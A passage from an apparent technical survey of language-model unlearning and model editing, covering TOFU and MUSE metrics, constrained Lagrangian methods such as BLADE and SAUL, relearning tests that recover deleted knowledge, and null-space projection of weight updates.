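- a score based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of false answers with that of a reworded true one.

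The false answers use the same template as the true one, for example with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" as an author's genre. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so it is low if any one of them is near zero.

Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio on every question about the deleted authors and compare the results with those of a model trained without these authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and with two deleted authors the test uses just 40 questions.

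MUSE tests the removal of real text from Llama-2 7B. The forget set comes from the Harry Potter books or, in MUSE-News, from BBC articles. MUSE measures whether the model can still reproduce this text word for word, answer questions about its content, and answer questions about the retained text. It also tests larger forget sets and several deletions in a row (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026, *BLADE*).

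### Why a fixed penalty guarantees nothing

Suppose a model is being trained using gradient difference with a weight of 1, and the probability of the deleted answers is already down to 0.01. Reducing it to 0.0001 lowers the objective by 4.6, which is enough to offset a fall in the probability of every retained answer from 0.9 to 0.009. The model would lose nearly everything it was meant to retain, while the change in the deleted answers would be hardly noticeable.

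A larger weight on the retain loss penalizes damage more heavily, but the best weight varies. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss to remove a tenth of the TOFU authors, raising the weight from 0 to 5 steadily improved model utility, but forget quality was best at around 2. They chose a weight of 5 to remove half the authors and 12 to remove nine-tenths.

Sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the best solution that a constraint allows. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with one variable, x, between 0 and 90 degrees. If cos x is the forgetting loss and sin x is the retain loss, and the retain loss may not exceed 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = 30°, with a forgetting loss of 0.87. Minimising the weighted sum cos x + c sin x does not give 30° for any value of c. When c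 is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the retain loss is 1, twice the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where the retain loss is 0 but nothing is forgotten.

It is unclear how often the trade-off between deletion and damage has this shape in a language model, and finding out would require first solving the constrained problem. Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network that had to have half its weights set to zero. This took seven full training runs with a penalty, while a constrained method can do it in one.

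### A limit on the retain loss

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, made retention a constraint:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1+\alpha)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)$$

The developer chooses α, the largest proportional rise allowed in the retain loss. If the original loss is 0.50 and α is 0.1, the limit is 0.55. The typical probability of a correct token may then fall from about 0.61 to 0.58.

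To enforce the limit, they use the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This looks like a penalised loss, except that the multiplier λ changes during training. It rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is within it. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch from each set and calculate both losses.
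2. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η_θ (∇L_forget + λ∇L_retain).
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ + η_λ (L_retain − ε)}.

Entesari and colleagues skip the third step for the first few passes through the data, so that the model adapts to a fixed λ before λ starts to change. They estimate the retain loss from a small batch, which avoids the computation that had deterred Zhu and colleagues but makes each check approximate.

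Here is how four updates might go, with a limit of 0.55, a starting λ of 1 and a multiplier step size η_λ of 2. The retain losses are invented.

| Update | Retain loss | Amount over the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 1.48 |

λ adds up past violations, so it is slow to react. At the fourth update, the model is well within the limit, but λ is still almost 50% above its starting value. If the retain loss stayed at 0.45, λ would take another eight updates to reach zero. Training would then ignore the retain set until the loss exceeded 0.55 again. With projection, as in norm-constrained fine-tuning, the weights are back inside the limit after every step. With a multiplier, the model can exceed the limit for many steps and may still exceed it when training ends.

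### Flattening the logits

Entesari and colleagues also replaced gradient ascent with a forgetting loss that has a minimum. For each token of a deleted answer, they take the highest logit, subtract the average of all V logits in the vocabulary, and square the result:

$$\left(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_k\right)^2$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 6, 2, 2 and 2, the average logit is 3, the loss is 9, and the first token has a probability of 0.95. If training lowers that token's logit to 3, the loss falls to 0.56 and the probability to 0.48. The loss reaches zero when all the logits are equal and every token has a probability of 0.25.

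Maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, has the same target as the flattening loss, but its gradient becomes very small near that target. For the top token, the gradient is about 2V times smaller than that of the flattening loss, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is a factor of roughly 250,000. Entesari and colleagues therefore expected their flattening loss to train faster and more stably.

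The answer can remain in the model even when the loss is low. For example, with logits of 3, 2, 2 and 2, the first token is still the most likely, so a model that always picks the top token would still give it. The loss also covers only the final output, not the earlier layers.

### Where the theory needs convexity

The method uses duality. If a model breaks the limit, raising λ increases the Lagrangian without bound, so the constrained problem is equivalent to finding the θ that minimises the Lagrangian's maximum over λ. This is impractical to calculate, so the algorithm tries to solve the dual problem instead. The dual problem is to minimise the Lagrangian over θ for each λ, then choose the λ that makes this minimum largest. The two problems have the same optimal value if both losses are convex and some model lies strictly within the limit.

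The original model satisfies the first condition whenever α is above zero. Convexity means that a weighted average of two models never has a higher loss than the same weighted average of their losses. This holds if a model can be any function from prompts to logits, because one can average the logits. It does not hold for the weights of a neural network. Two networks can contain the same units in a different order and give identical answers, but a network made by averaging their weights usually gives worse answers.

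Entesari and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that large models are flexible enough for the theory to hold approximately. That is a reasonable hope, but the theory may not hold for a particular training run. In the example with cos x and sin x, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer with a multiplier, but only by using a rule that depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated total.

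### Results on TOFU

Entesari and colleagues removed a tenth of the invented authors from four models and compared their method with five others, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU. Their measure of forget success is the harmonic mean of the truth ratio on the deleted authors, one minus the probability of the correct answers, and one minus the ROUGE score. They also had a language model rate the fluency of the answers from 0 to 10. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

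| Model | Model utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.660 | 0.083 | 9.83 |
| Trained without the deleted authors | 0.645 | 0.694 | 9.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.529 | 0.583 | 8.20 |
| NPO | 0.514 | 0.676 | 9.31 |
| RMU | 0.644 | 0.561 | 9.50 |
| Constrained method | 0.680 | 0.914 | 7.76 |

Utility rose above its starting value, probably because the model continued to train on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember. Utility also rose on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.628 to 0.725, but fell on Google's Gemma 7B, from 0.638 to 0.602.

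A forget success of 0.914 is not clearly better than the 0.694 scored by the model that was never trained on the deleted authors. That model gets some answers partly right by guessing and by using phrasing it learned in training, while a model with flattened logits does neither. Entesari and colleagues themselves warn that excessive forgetting can make deleted data easier to relearn.

The loss of fluency probably has the same cause, since the output is close to random when all tokens are almost equally likely. Entesari and colleagues report that the model remained fluent on other questions. Nonsense on the deleted topic may be acceptable for dangerous knowledge, but a company that deletes a customer's address is unlikely to want its chatbot to produce it whenever someone mentions that customer.

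The comparison also favours the new method because all the baselines used a retention weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues had found that a weight of about 2 worked best for NPO on a forget set of the same size, although with a different model. Entesari and colleagues changed both the forgetting loss and the way they protected retention, so their main results don't show how much the limit itself contributed. A run with the flattening loss and a well-chosen fixed weight would have helped to separate the two effects. They also did not test whether the deleted answers returned after further training.

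### A limit on loss did not protect the answers

The method did much worse on MUSE-News. Llama-2 7B's ROUGE score on questions about retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, below the 0.455 to 0.516 scored by the baselines that Entesari and colleagues tested. The 13B version's score rose slightly, from 0.430 to 0.452.

The limit applied to the average loss on training text, while the ROUGE score measures whether the model can answer questions. A model can predict the retained articles almost as well as before and still answer questions about them badly. The 7B run may also have ended above its limit, since the main results include neither α nor the final retain loss. Ramirez and colleagues also note that, in general, a model can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

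A limit on the average loss can also allow heavy damage to a few facts, such as those most closely related to the deleted one. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses the same weakness in a different problem, fine-tuning a model without losing its safety training. The method limits the share of examples whose loss may rise by more than a set amount. Before each step, it checks whether the step would push the model towards the limit too fast and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. It does not use a multiplier that accumulates violations.

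When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reran the 2025 method on MUSE-News with Llama-2 7B, the retain score was 0.508. The model scored only 0.092 on verbatim recall of the deleted articles, but 0.525 on questions about them, against 0.324 for a model trained without them. Entesari and colleagues had combined these two scores in a harmonic mean, which would be only 0.16 for the rerun. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so it can make a deletion look successful when the model has stopped quoting the text but can still answer questions about it.

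### Repeated deletions and reworded questions

The 2025 method was also unstable in the rerun. Its combined score for forgetting and retention was about 0.58 after one deletion, 0.02 after a second, and 0.005 when the forget set was four times larger. During training, the retain loss repeatedly rose and fell, as one might expect with a multiplier that updates slowly.

BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, keeps a limit on the retain loss but makes four changes:

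- λ rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly afterwards. If it fell at a tenth of the speed in the four updates above, it would end at 1.68 instead of 1.48.
- The forgetting loss for each token is max(0, τ log V − H), where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and τ is a chosen fraction. Once the prediction is uncertain enough, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero.
- Before each forgetting step, the model takes several ordinary training steps on retained data to repair earlier damage.
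- The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only LoRA adapters. These are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix, and they amount to about 0.2% of the parameters of a 7B model.

On MUSE-News, BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 through four successive deletions and at four times the scale, but the 2025 method did slightly better than BLADE on a single deletion.

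In tests on MUSE Books, the limit achieved little by itself. The full BLADE method scored 0.658 on retained knowledge. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues kept the limit but replaced BLADE's forgetting loss with gradient ascent, the score fell to 0.060, and with the flattening loss it fell to zero. With BLADE's own loss but without the adapters, it was 0.306. These are single runs, and the other settings may have favored BLADE's loss, but a limit enforced by a multiplier evidently did not stop an aggressive forgetting loss from destroying most of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

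The 2025 method was also less effective when questions were reworded. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used it to remove information about two TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B, then had a GPT model judge the answers. The share of correct answers fell from 82.5% to 8.3% on the original questions, but only from 50.0% to 36.7% on reworded ones. Much of the apparent deletion therefore depended on the exact wording, as earlier tests had found for norm-constrained fine-tuning.

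### Setting the required degree of deletion

All these methods delete as much as they can within a limit on damage. One can instead set how much the model must forget and then minimise the damage. This approach suits dangerous knowledge, where partial deletion may be worthless.

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, developed this reversed form for image generators. If q is the original model's distribution over images, q_u the distribution of unwanted images, and p the new model's, they solve

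$$\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_u) \ge b$$

The new model stays as close as possible to the old model's distribution, q, while keeping at least a distance b from the distribution of unwanted content, q_u. The solution is proportional to a power of q divided by a power of q_u, so images that are likely under q_u become less likely. This can also shift wanted images that resemble the unwanted ones. In a small example, Khalafi and colleagues avoided this side effect by limiting how likely the new model's images are, on average, under q_u.

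The original and dual problems have the same optimal value, even though the constraint on distance is not convex. The proof concerns distributions, not network weights. It also relies on images varying continuously, so it does not carry over directly to text, which consists of separate tokens. The version that limits likelihood is convex, and its proof should carry over more easily. In experiments on a text-to-image model, the constrained method changed the model less than equal weighting did for the same degree of deletion.

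SAUL applies the reversed form to language models:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L(R;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(F;\theta) \ge c$$

A threshold c of 4.6 would limit the typical probability of a token in the deleted answers to at most 0.01. The multiplier now applies to the forgetting term. It rises until the model has forgotten enough, then falls, and once it reaches zero, training continues on the retain set alone. This gives gradient ascent a stopping point, which it otherwise lacks. Choi and colleagues also require the threshold to hold for the version of the model, within a small distance in weight space, from which the deleted answers are easiest to recover. They caution that this does not ensure resistance to adversarial prompts or relearning.

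Their experiments isolate the effect of the constraint better than the 2025 ones, because they tuned every method to forget about the same amount. They removed two authors from Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the judged accuracy on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, using a harmonic mean:

| Method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimiser with separate states for forgetting and retention | 61.9 | 64.8 |
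| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The constraint produced a modest gain for the three existing methods and a large one for SAUL. Most of SAUL's gain came from questions about real authors, where accuracy was 71.4% with the constraint and 41.4% without it. This is good evidence that stopping at a threshold spares related knowledge. But even with the constraint, removing two authors lowered accuracy on the other 198 from 90.0% to 68.3%.

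Part of this damage may come from making the model forget too much. Choi and colleagues tuned the methods to reach a ROUGE score of about 0.03 on the deleted authors. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that the same kind of model scored 0.414 when it had never been trained on those authors, because even a wrong answer shares many words with the right one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold for how much forgetting is enough may depend on the data, the model and the measure.

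For hazardous knowledge, a more natural target is the accuracy of random guessing. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, Choi and colleagues reduced a 7B model's accuracy to about 26% on biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 54.2%. BLUR, a method without an explicit threshold, removed about as much of the hazardous knowledge and scored 54.0% on MMLU, so the constraint gave almost no advantage on this test.

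## Whether deleted facts return after further training (2024 to 2026)

Patil and colleagues tried to extract deleted answers without changing the model. But anyone who downloads a model can also train it further, to recover deleted knowledge or just to adapt the model to a new task. A deletion that resists clever questions may not survive that training.

### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

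One test of whether a model still holds deleted facts is to teach it those facts again and measure how quickly it learns them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this test lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model should relearn facts it has really lost. The training also supplies the answers, so a high score afterward doesn't show that the model had retained them.

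One relearning test randomly splits the deleted facts into two groups, T and V, then trains the model on T and tests it on V. Suppose a model has to forget that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Training it on the king's date gives no clue to the game's, so if the model then gets the game's date right much more often than guessing would allow, that date was still in the weights.

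Training a model on some of the deleted facts (T) can bring back the others (V). This may happen because the deletion method left the facts in place and taught the model a general tendency to answer such questions wrongly. Training on T would then reverse that tendency for V as well.

Deeb and Roger also define removal formally. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after deletion. The information is gone if

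$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had fully lost the date would have the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. The definition suits only answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

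Recovering V is strong evidence that it was still in the weights, but failing to recover it does not show that it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on T does not restore V. The test also needs a batch of deleted facts, so a developer who has deleted only one person's address cannot use it directly.

### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts from its original training: the dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap, and WMDP questions. They filtered the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 so that no question would help answer another, then put 628 in T and 157 in V.

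They deleted the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training on false answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The deletion used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the results did not depend on a single format. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

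The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Most of the knowledge was still there, though the rate slightly overstates how much came back, because guessing earns 25% on a question with four choices. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 53%, which is 79% of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, but training on T still restored high accuracy on the deleted dates. Protecting the retained knowledge was therefore not what had prevented removal.

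The researchers also checked that the relearning test can detect knowledge that is still present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the relearning test raised it to 83%. Constrained fine-tuning of a single layer may likewise hide a fact without removing it from other layers.

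When the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to chance. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse.

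This contrast comes from one dataset, and a small error in an earlier version of that dataset had hidden it. A few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the deleted birthdays did come back in tests with that version. If the corrected result holds more widely, tests on TOFU may overstate how durable a deletion is, because models also learn TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

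Deleted knowledge can return even when the new training is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, deleted biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and then trained the model on general web text. With RMU, accuracy on biology questions fell from 69.6% to 13.6%, then rose to 69.5% after the further training. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, it fell to 11.7%, then rose to 71.3%. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough. The low scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models were often not choosing an answer. Part of the recovery therefore came from the models answering again, but they would not have scored about 70% without knowledge of biology.

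Further training on unrelated text does not always restore deleted facts. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on a few samples of deleted or related text fully restored the knowledge in its unlearned models, while training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not. A deletion could therefore survive routine fine-tuning but be reversed by someone who chooses the training data for that purpose.

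### Methods built to resist relearning

By 2024, researchers had designed methods to make harmful fine-tuning harder. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model treated with one of these methods, RepNoise, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but they had to try more training settings than usual.

Later work reports partial progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests MCU, an addition that targets the minor components of a model's internal vectors (the directions in which they vary least). It compares models with and without MCU that had forgotten nearly the same amount, under the same limit for loss on Wikipedia text. After the relearning test, the models with MCU had recovered less of what they had forgotten on both datasets. Matching the models makes the comparison more convincing, because a model that has forgotten less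 has less to recover.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests further training on real facts unrelated to the deleted ones and, separately, on the retain set. In one test, accuracy on the deleted facts still rose to 58%.

A weak retraining test can make any deletion look permanent. When Chen and colleagues varied the training data and settings, several combinations recovered almost none of the deleted facts, whichever method had been used to remove them.

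### Why a cap could make a deletion easier to reverse

A cap on weight change protects other knowledge by keeping the model near its original weights, which also hold the deleted fact.

Being close does not mean that further training will lead back, but there is a reason why it might. Suppose the original weights are at a minimum of the loss on retained data, H describes the curvature of that loss, and the deletion changed the weights by Δ. The gradient at the new weights is then approximately HΔ, so one training step on retained data with step size η gives

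$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\Delta$$

where I is now the identity matrix. In directions where the loss curves upwards, each step shrinks the change. If a step removes 10% of it, only 12% is left after 20 steps. In directions where the loss is flat, the change stays.

This calculation assumes the model is at a minimum, which large language models seldom are, but it shows how training on retained data alone could undo a deletion. It also holds only near the original weights. A model that has moved far enough may be in a different region of low loss, where further training would not tend to return it to those weights.

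*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning predicted its resistance to relearning. The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. One experiment tried to remove the influence of unusual airplane images. Several methods lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%, close to that of a model retrained without them. Fine-tuning on the other training images alone then raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

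Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights the least. They also measured accuracy along a straight line between the original and the unlearned weights. They found a barrier of high loss between the original and the retrained model, but none for easily reversed methods such as SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs on deleted images away from the original ones. Distance predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did. A method designed to create such a barrier did so without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

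Two of their methods push the weights away from their original values, the opposite of capping the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on retained images. The other adds a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, ten times the cap of 0.002 that worked for BERT-Base, although the two networks are very different. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images, which is the kind of damage a cap is meant to prevent.

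These results may not carry over to language models. For example, lowering the precision of the weights did not bring back deleted images in these classifiers, but it can bring back deleted text in language models.

### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues tested the distance argument on language models and found that which weights moved mattered more than how far they moved. They reason that because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, training on retained text cannot move a weight whose input is active on deleted text but zero on retained text. A deletion made in such a weight should last, even if the change is small.

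They score each weight by how much more it matters to the deleted text than to the retained text:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^{f}_{j}}{x^{r}_{j} + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^{r}_{j}}{x^{f}_{j} + \epsilon}$$

Here xᶠ and xʳ measure how active input j is on deleted and retained text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.1 whose input has an activity of 4 on deleted text and 1 on retained text has F = 0.4 and R = 0.025. The forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, compares these scores with D, the squared change in each weight:

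$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the weights with the highest scores, so FRAG is high when a deletion changes weights that matter mostly to the deleted text. Chen and colleagues also used this idea in a deletion method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets such weights to zero.

They compared methods on TOFU by extraction strength. If someone has to supply six of an answer's ten tokens before the model completes the rest exactly, the strength is 0.4. The results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over three sizes of forget set, were:

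| Method | L2 distance | Strength after deletion | After training on retained data | After training on retained and deleted data | Utility after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the deleted authors | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.363 | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 1.506 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 1.488 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
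| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP | 182.2 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but after training that included the deleted data, the strength was 0.281 for NPO and 0.755 for RMU. Selective pruning, which removes whole neurons, moved the weights slightly further than FRP but left much more of the deleted information recoverable.

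Training on deleted data supplies the answers, so recovery in that column does not by itself show that the weights still held them. But the same training raised a model that had never seen the authors only to 0.082 (first row), so the higher scores in that column do show that the weights still held the answers.

Across 30 models, the rank correlation between L2 distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. For FRAG, the correlation was −0.78. Without the FRP models, which could have favoured FRAG, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for FRAG. This is good evidence against distance as a general predictor of recovery in language models, although all 30 models came from five methods applied to two small Llama models.

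A model's weights can move far without the model losing much information, so distance alone can mislead. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5 14B, moving them by 403.8, nearly as far as FRP did. The model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training recovered nothing because the noise had deleted so little.

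FRP's advantage is smaller than it first appears in the table. After training on retained data alone, its strength was 0.096, compared with 0.108 for NPO, and NPO kept far more utility. On the smaller Llama model, though, FRP was clearly ahead in this test too. On Qwen, FRP lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 42.9%, and training on retained data did not raise it again. But that accuracy is still far above guessing, and MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

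For constrained fine-tuning, these results mean that the size of δ alone does not determine whether a deletion lasts. But an L-infinity cap tends to spread small changes over nearly all the weights, including those the model uses for retained text, and further training can easily undo the changes to those weights. Restricting which weights may change could avoid this, provided that the model seldom uses the chosen weights for retained data.

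### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (September 2025) argued in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to destroy the model's general abilities. They tested six methods, including versions of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured recovery without further training, by emphasising keywords in the question, and measured damage by the share of irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

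Five snapshots were taken during each deletion, and training continued slightly longer than recommended. With NPO plus a KL penalty, most of the knowledge was recoverable at first, and the model was badly damaged by the end. RMU did less damage, but more training hardly reduced the amount of knowledge that could be recovered. No method came close to preventing both recovery and damage.

Their recovery rates, which averaged between 31% and 54% depending on the dataset, probably overestimate how much information the models retained. The researchers tried many keyword combinations for each question, and repeated attempts at a four-choice question can hit the right answer by chance. However, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also found the trade-off when it varied the strength of a penalty meant to make deletion more robust. At the weakest setting, the model was highly vulnerable to attack. Stronger settings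 made it less vulnerable, but its accuracy on other facts began to fall.

In a relearning test, a model that is too damaged to relearn can look like one whose knowledge was durably deleted. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B from which researchers had tried to delete hazardous knowledge. Retraining raised accuracy on that knowledge by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Testers should therefore report general ability alongside recovery. However, Deeb and Roger's strongest RMU runs show that even a badly damaged model can sometimes recover its deleted knowledge.

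Researchers have found this dilemma in the methods they tested, but they have not proved that every method must face it. In norm-constrained fine-tuning, a small δ risks leaving the fact recoverable, and a large δ risks damaging the model. None of these studies ran a relearning test on a model edited under this constraint, so how much δ affects recovery is still unknown.

### Do edits last longer?

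Model editing also produces changes that later training can undo. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, a study first released in November 2025, inserted new facts with MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit, which confines edits to directions that retained knowledge does not use. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, mostly commonsense reasoning questions. The table gives the success rate of 100 edits on zsRE:

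| Model and method | After editing | After fine-tuning with LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.33% | 84.74% | 98.50% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.00% | 58.37% | 81.16% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.18% | 67.80% | 18.04% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.33% | 57.96% | 21.83% |

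Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the edits in every row, and it weakened AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. Fine-tuning all the weights sometimes had almost no effect and sometimes erased most of the edits. Some of the largest drops may reflect a change in how the model answers, because zsRE requires the model to produce the new answer itself and the fine-tuning trained it on a different kind of question.

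Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that do not affect its loss. This cannot be the full explanation for a single weight matrix, because training on inputs orthogonal to the edited fact's key k\* would leave the output for k\* unchanged. Either the fine-tuning inputs must have components along some of the edit's directions, or changes in other layers must alter k\* before it reaches the edited matrix.

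One experiment shows that changes outside the edited layers are enough to weaken an edit. Researchers made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and tested them on CounterFact. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers cut the edits' success rate from 100% to 60.30%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers cut it to 57.80%, while fine-tuning all layers cut it to 90.55%. The researchers attribute the difference to larger changes per layer when fine-tuning updates fewer layers.

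Models also lose edited facts faster than facts from their original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, replaced 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and tracked 100 others that the model could already recall. They then trained the model on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after removing text that shared key words with the tested facts. Editing lowered accuracy on the 100 unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through the later training. The model retained a smaller share of the edited facts, and the size of the gap depended on the editing method.

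They also made edits by fine-tuning one layer. They set no cap on how far each weight could move, but used at most 25 Adam steps of 0.00005, so most weights could move by only about 0.00125, similar to the caps used in 2020. These edits lasted better than ROME's when the later training used web text, film reviews or instructions, but worse when it used factual statements in the same format as the edits.

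A model can lose an edit during further training without returning to its old answer. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, GPT-2 XL initially named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 0.258. After a ROME edit, it gave Apple a probability of 0.992. After two rounds of training on web text, its most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Across all 50 facts, the model usually moved to a related term and rarely back to the original answer.

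Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning an edited model can bring back the original fact or produce a third answer. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Another edit changed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and fine-tuning changed it back to India.

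Wen and Zhang's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that ROME erases previous knowledge well. They looked at the model's most likely answers, so an original answer such as Microsoft could still be among the top 20. Patil and colleagues had recovered nearly all the original answers from GPT-J after similar edits. Neither study trained an edited model on the original answers to some of the replaced facts and then asked about the others, which would be a stronger test. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning this way.

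## Confining the update to directions that retained knowledge does not use (2024 to 2026)

The null-space constraint allows a weight change of any size, as long as the change acts only on input directions that retained examples do not use. A cap on weight change, by contrast, limits how far the weights move but not which inputs the change affects. The null-space idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns one task after another without losing the earlier ones. By 2024, researchers had applied it to unlearning and model editing, and in 2026 several groups used it when fine-tuning language models to remove information.

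### Projecting a weight change

A weight matrix W turns an input vector k into an output Wk. If the matrix changes by Δ, the output changes by Δk. Let the columns of K₀ be the inputs that retained examples produce at this layer. Their outputs all stay the same if

$$\Delta K_0 = 0$$

Any proposed change can meet this condition after three steps:

1. Calculate K₀K₀ᵀ, the same kind of matrix that ROME uses to measure how strongly ordinary text uses each direction.
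2. Find its eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the squared lengths of the retained inputs along it, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no retained input uses that direction.
3. Put the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues side by side in a matrix Û, and replace Δ with ΔP, where

$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$$

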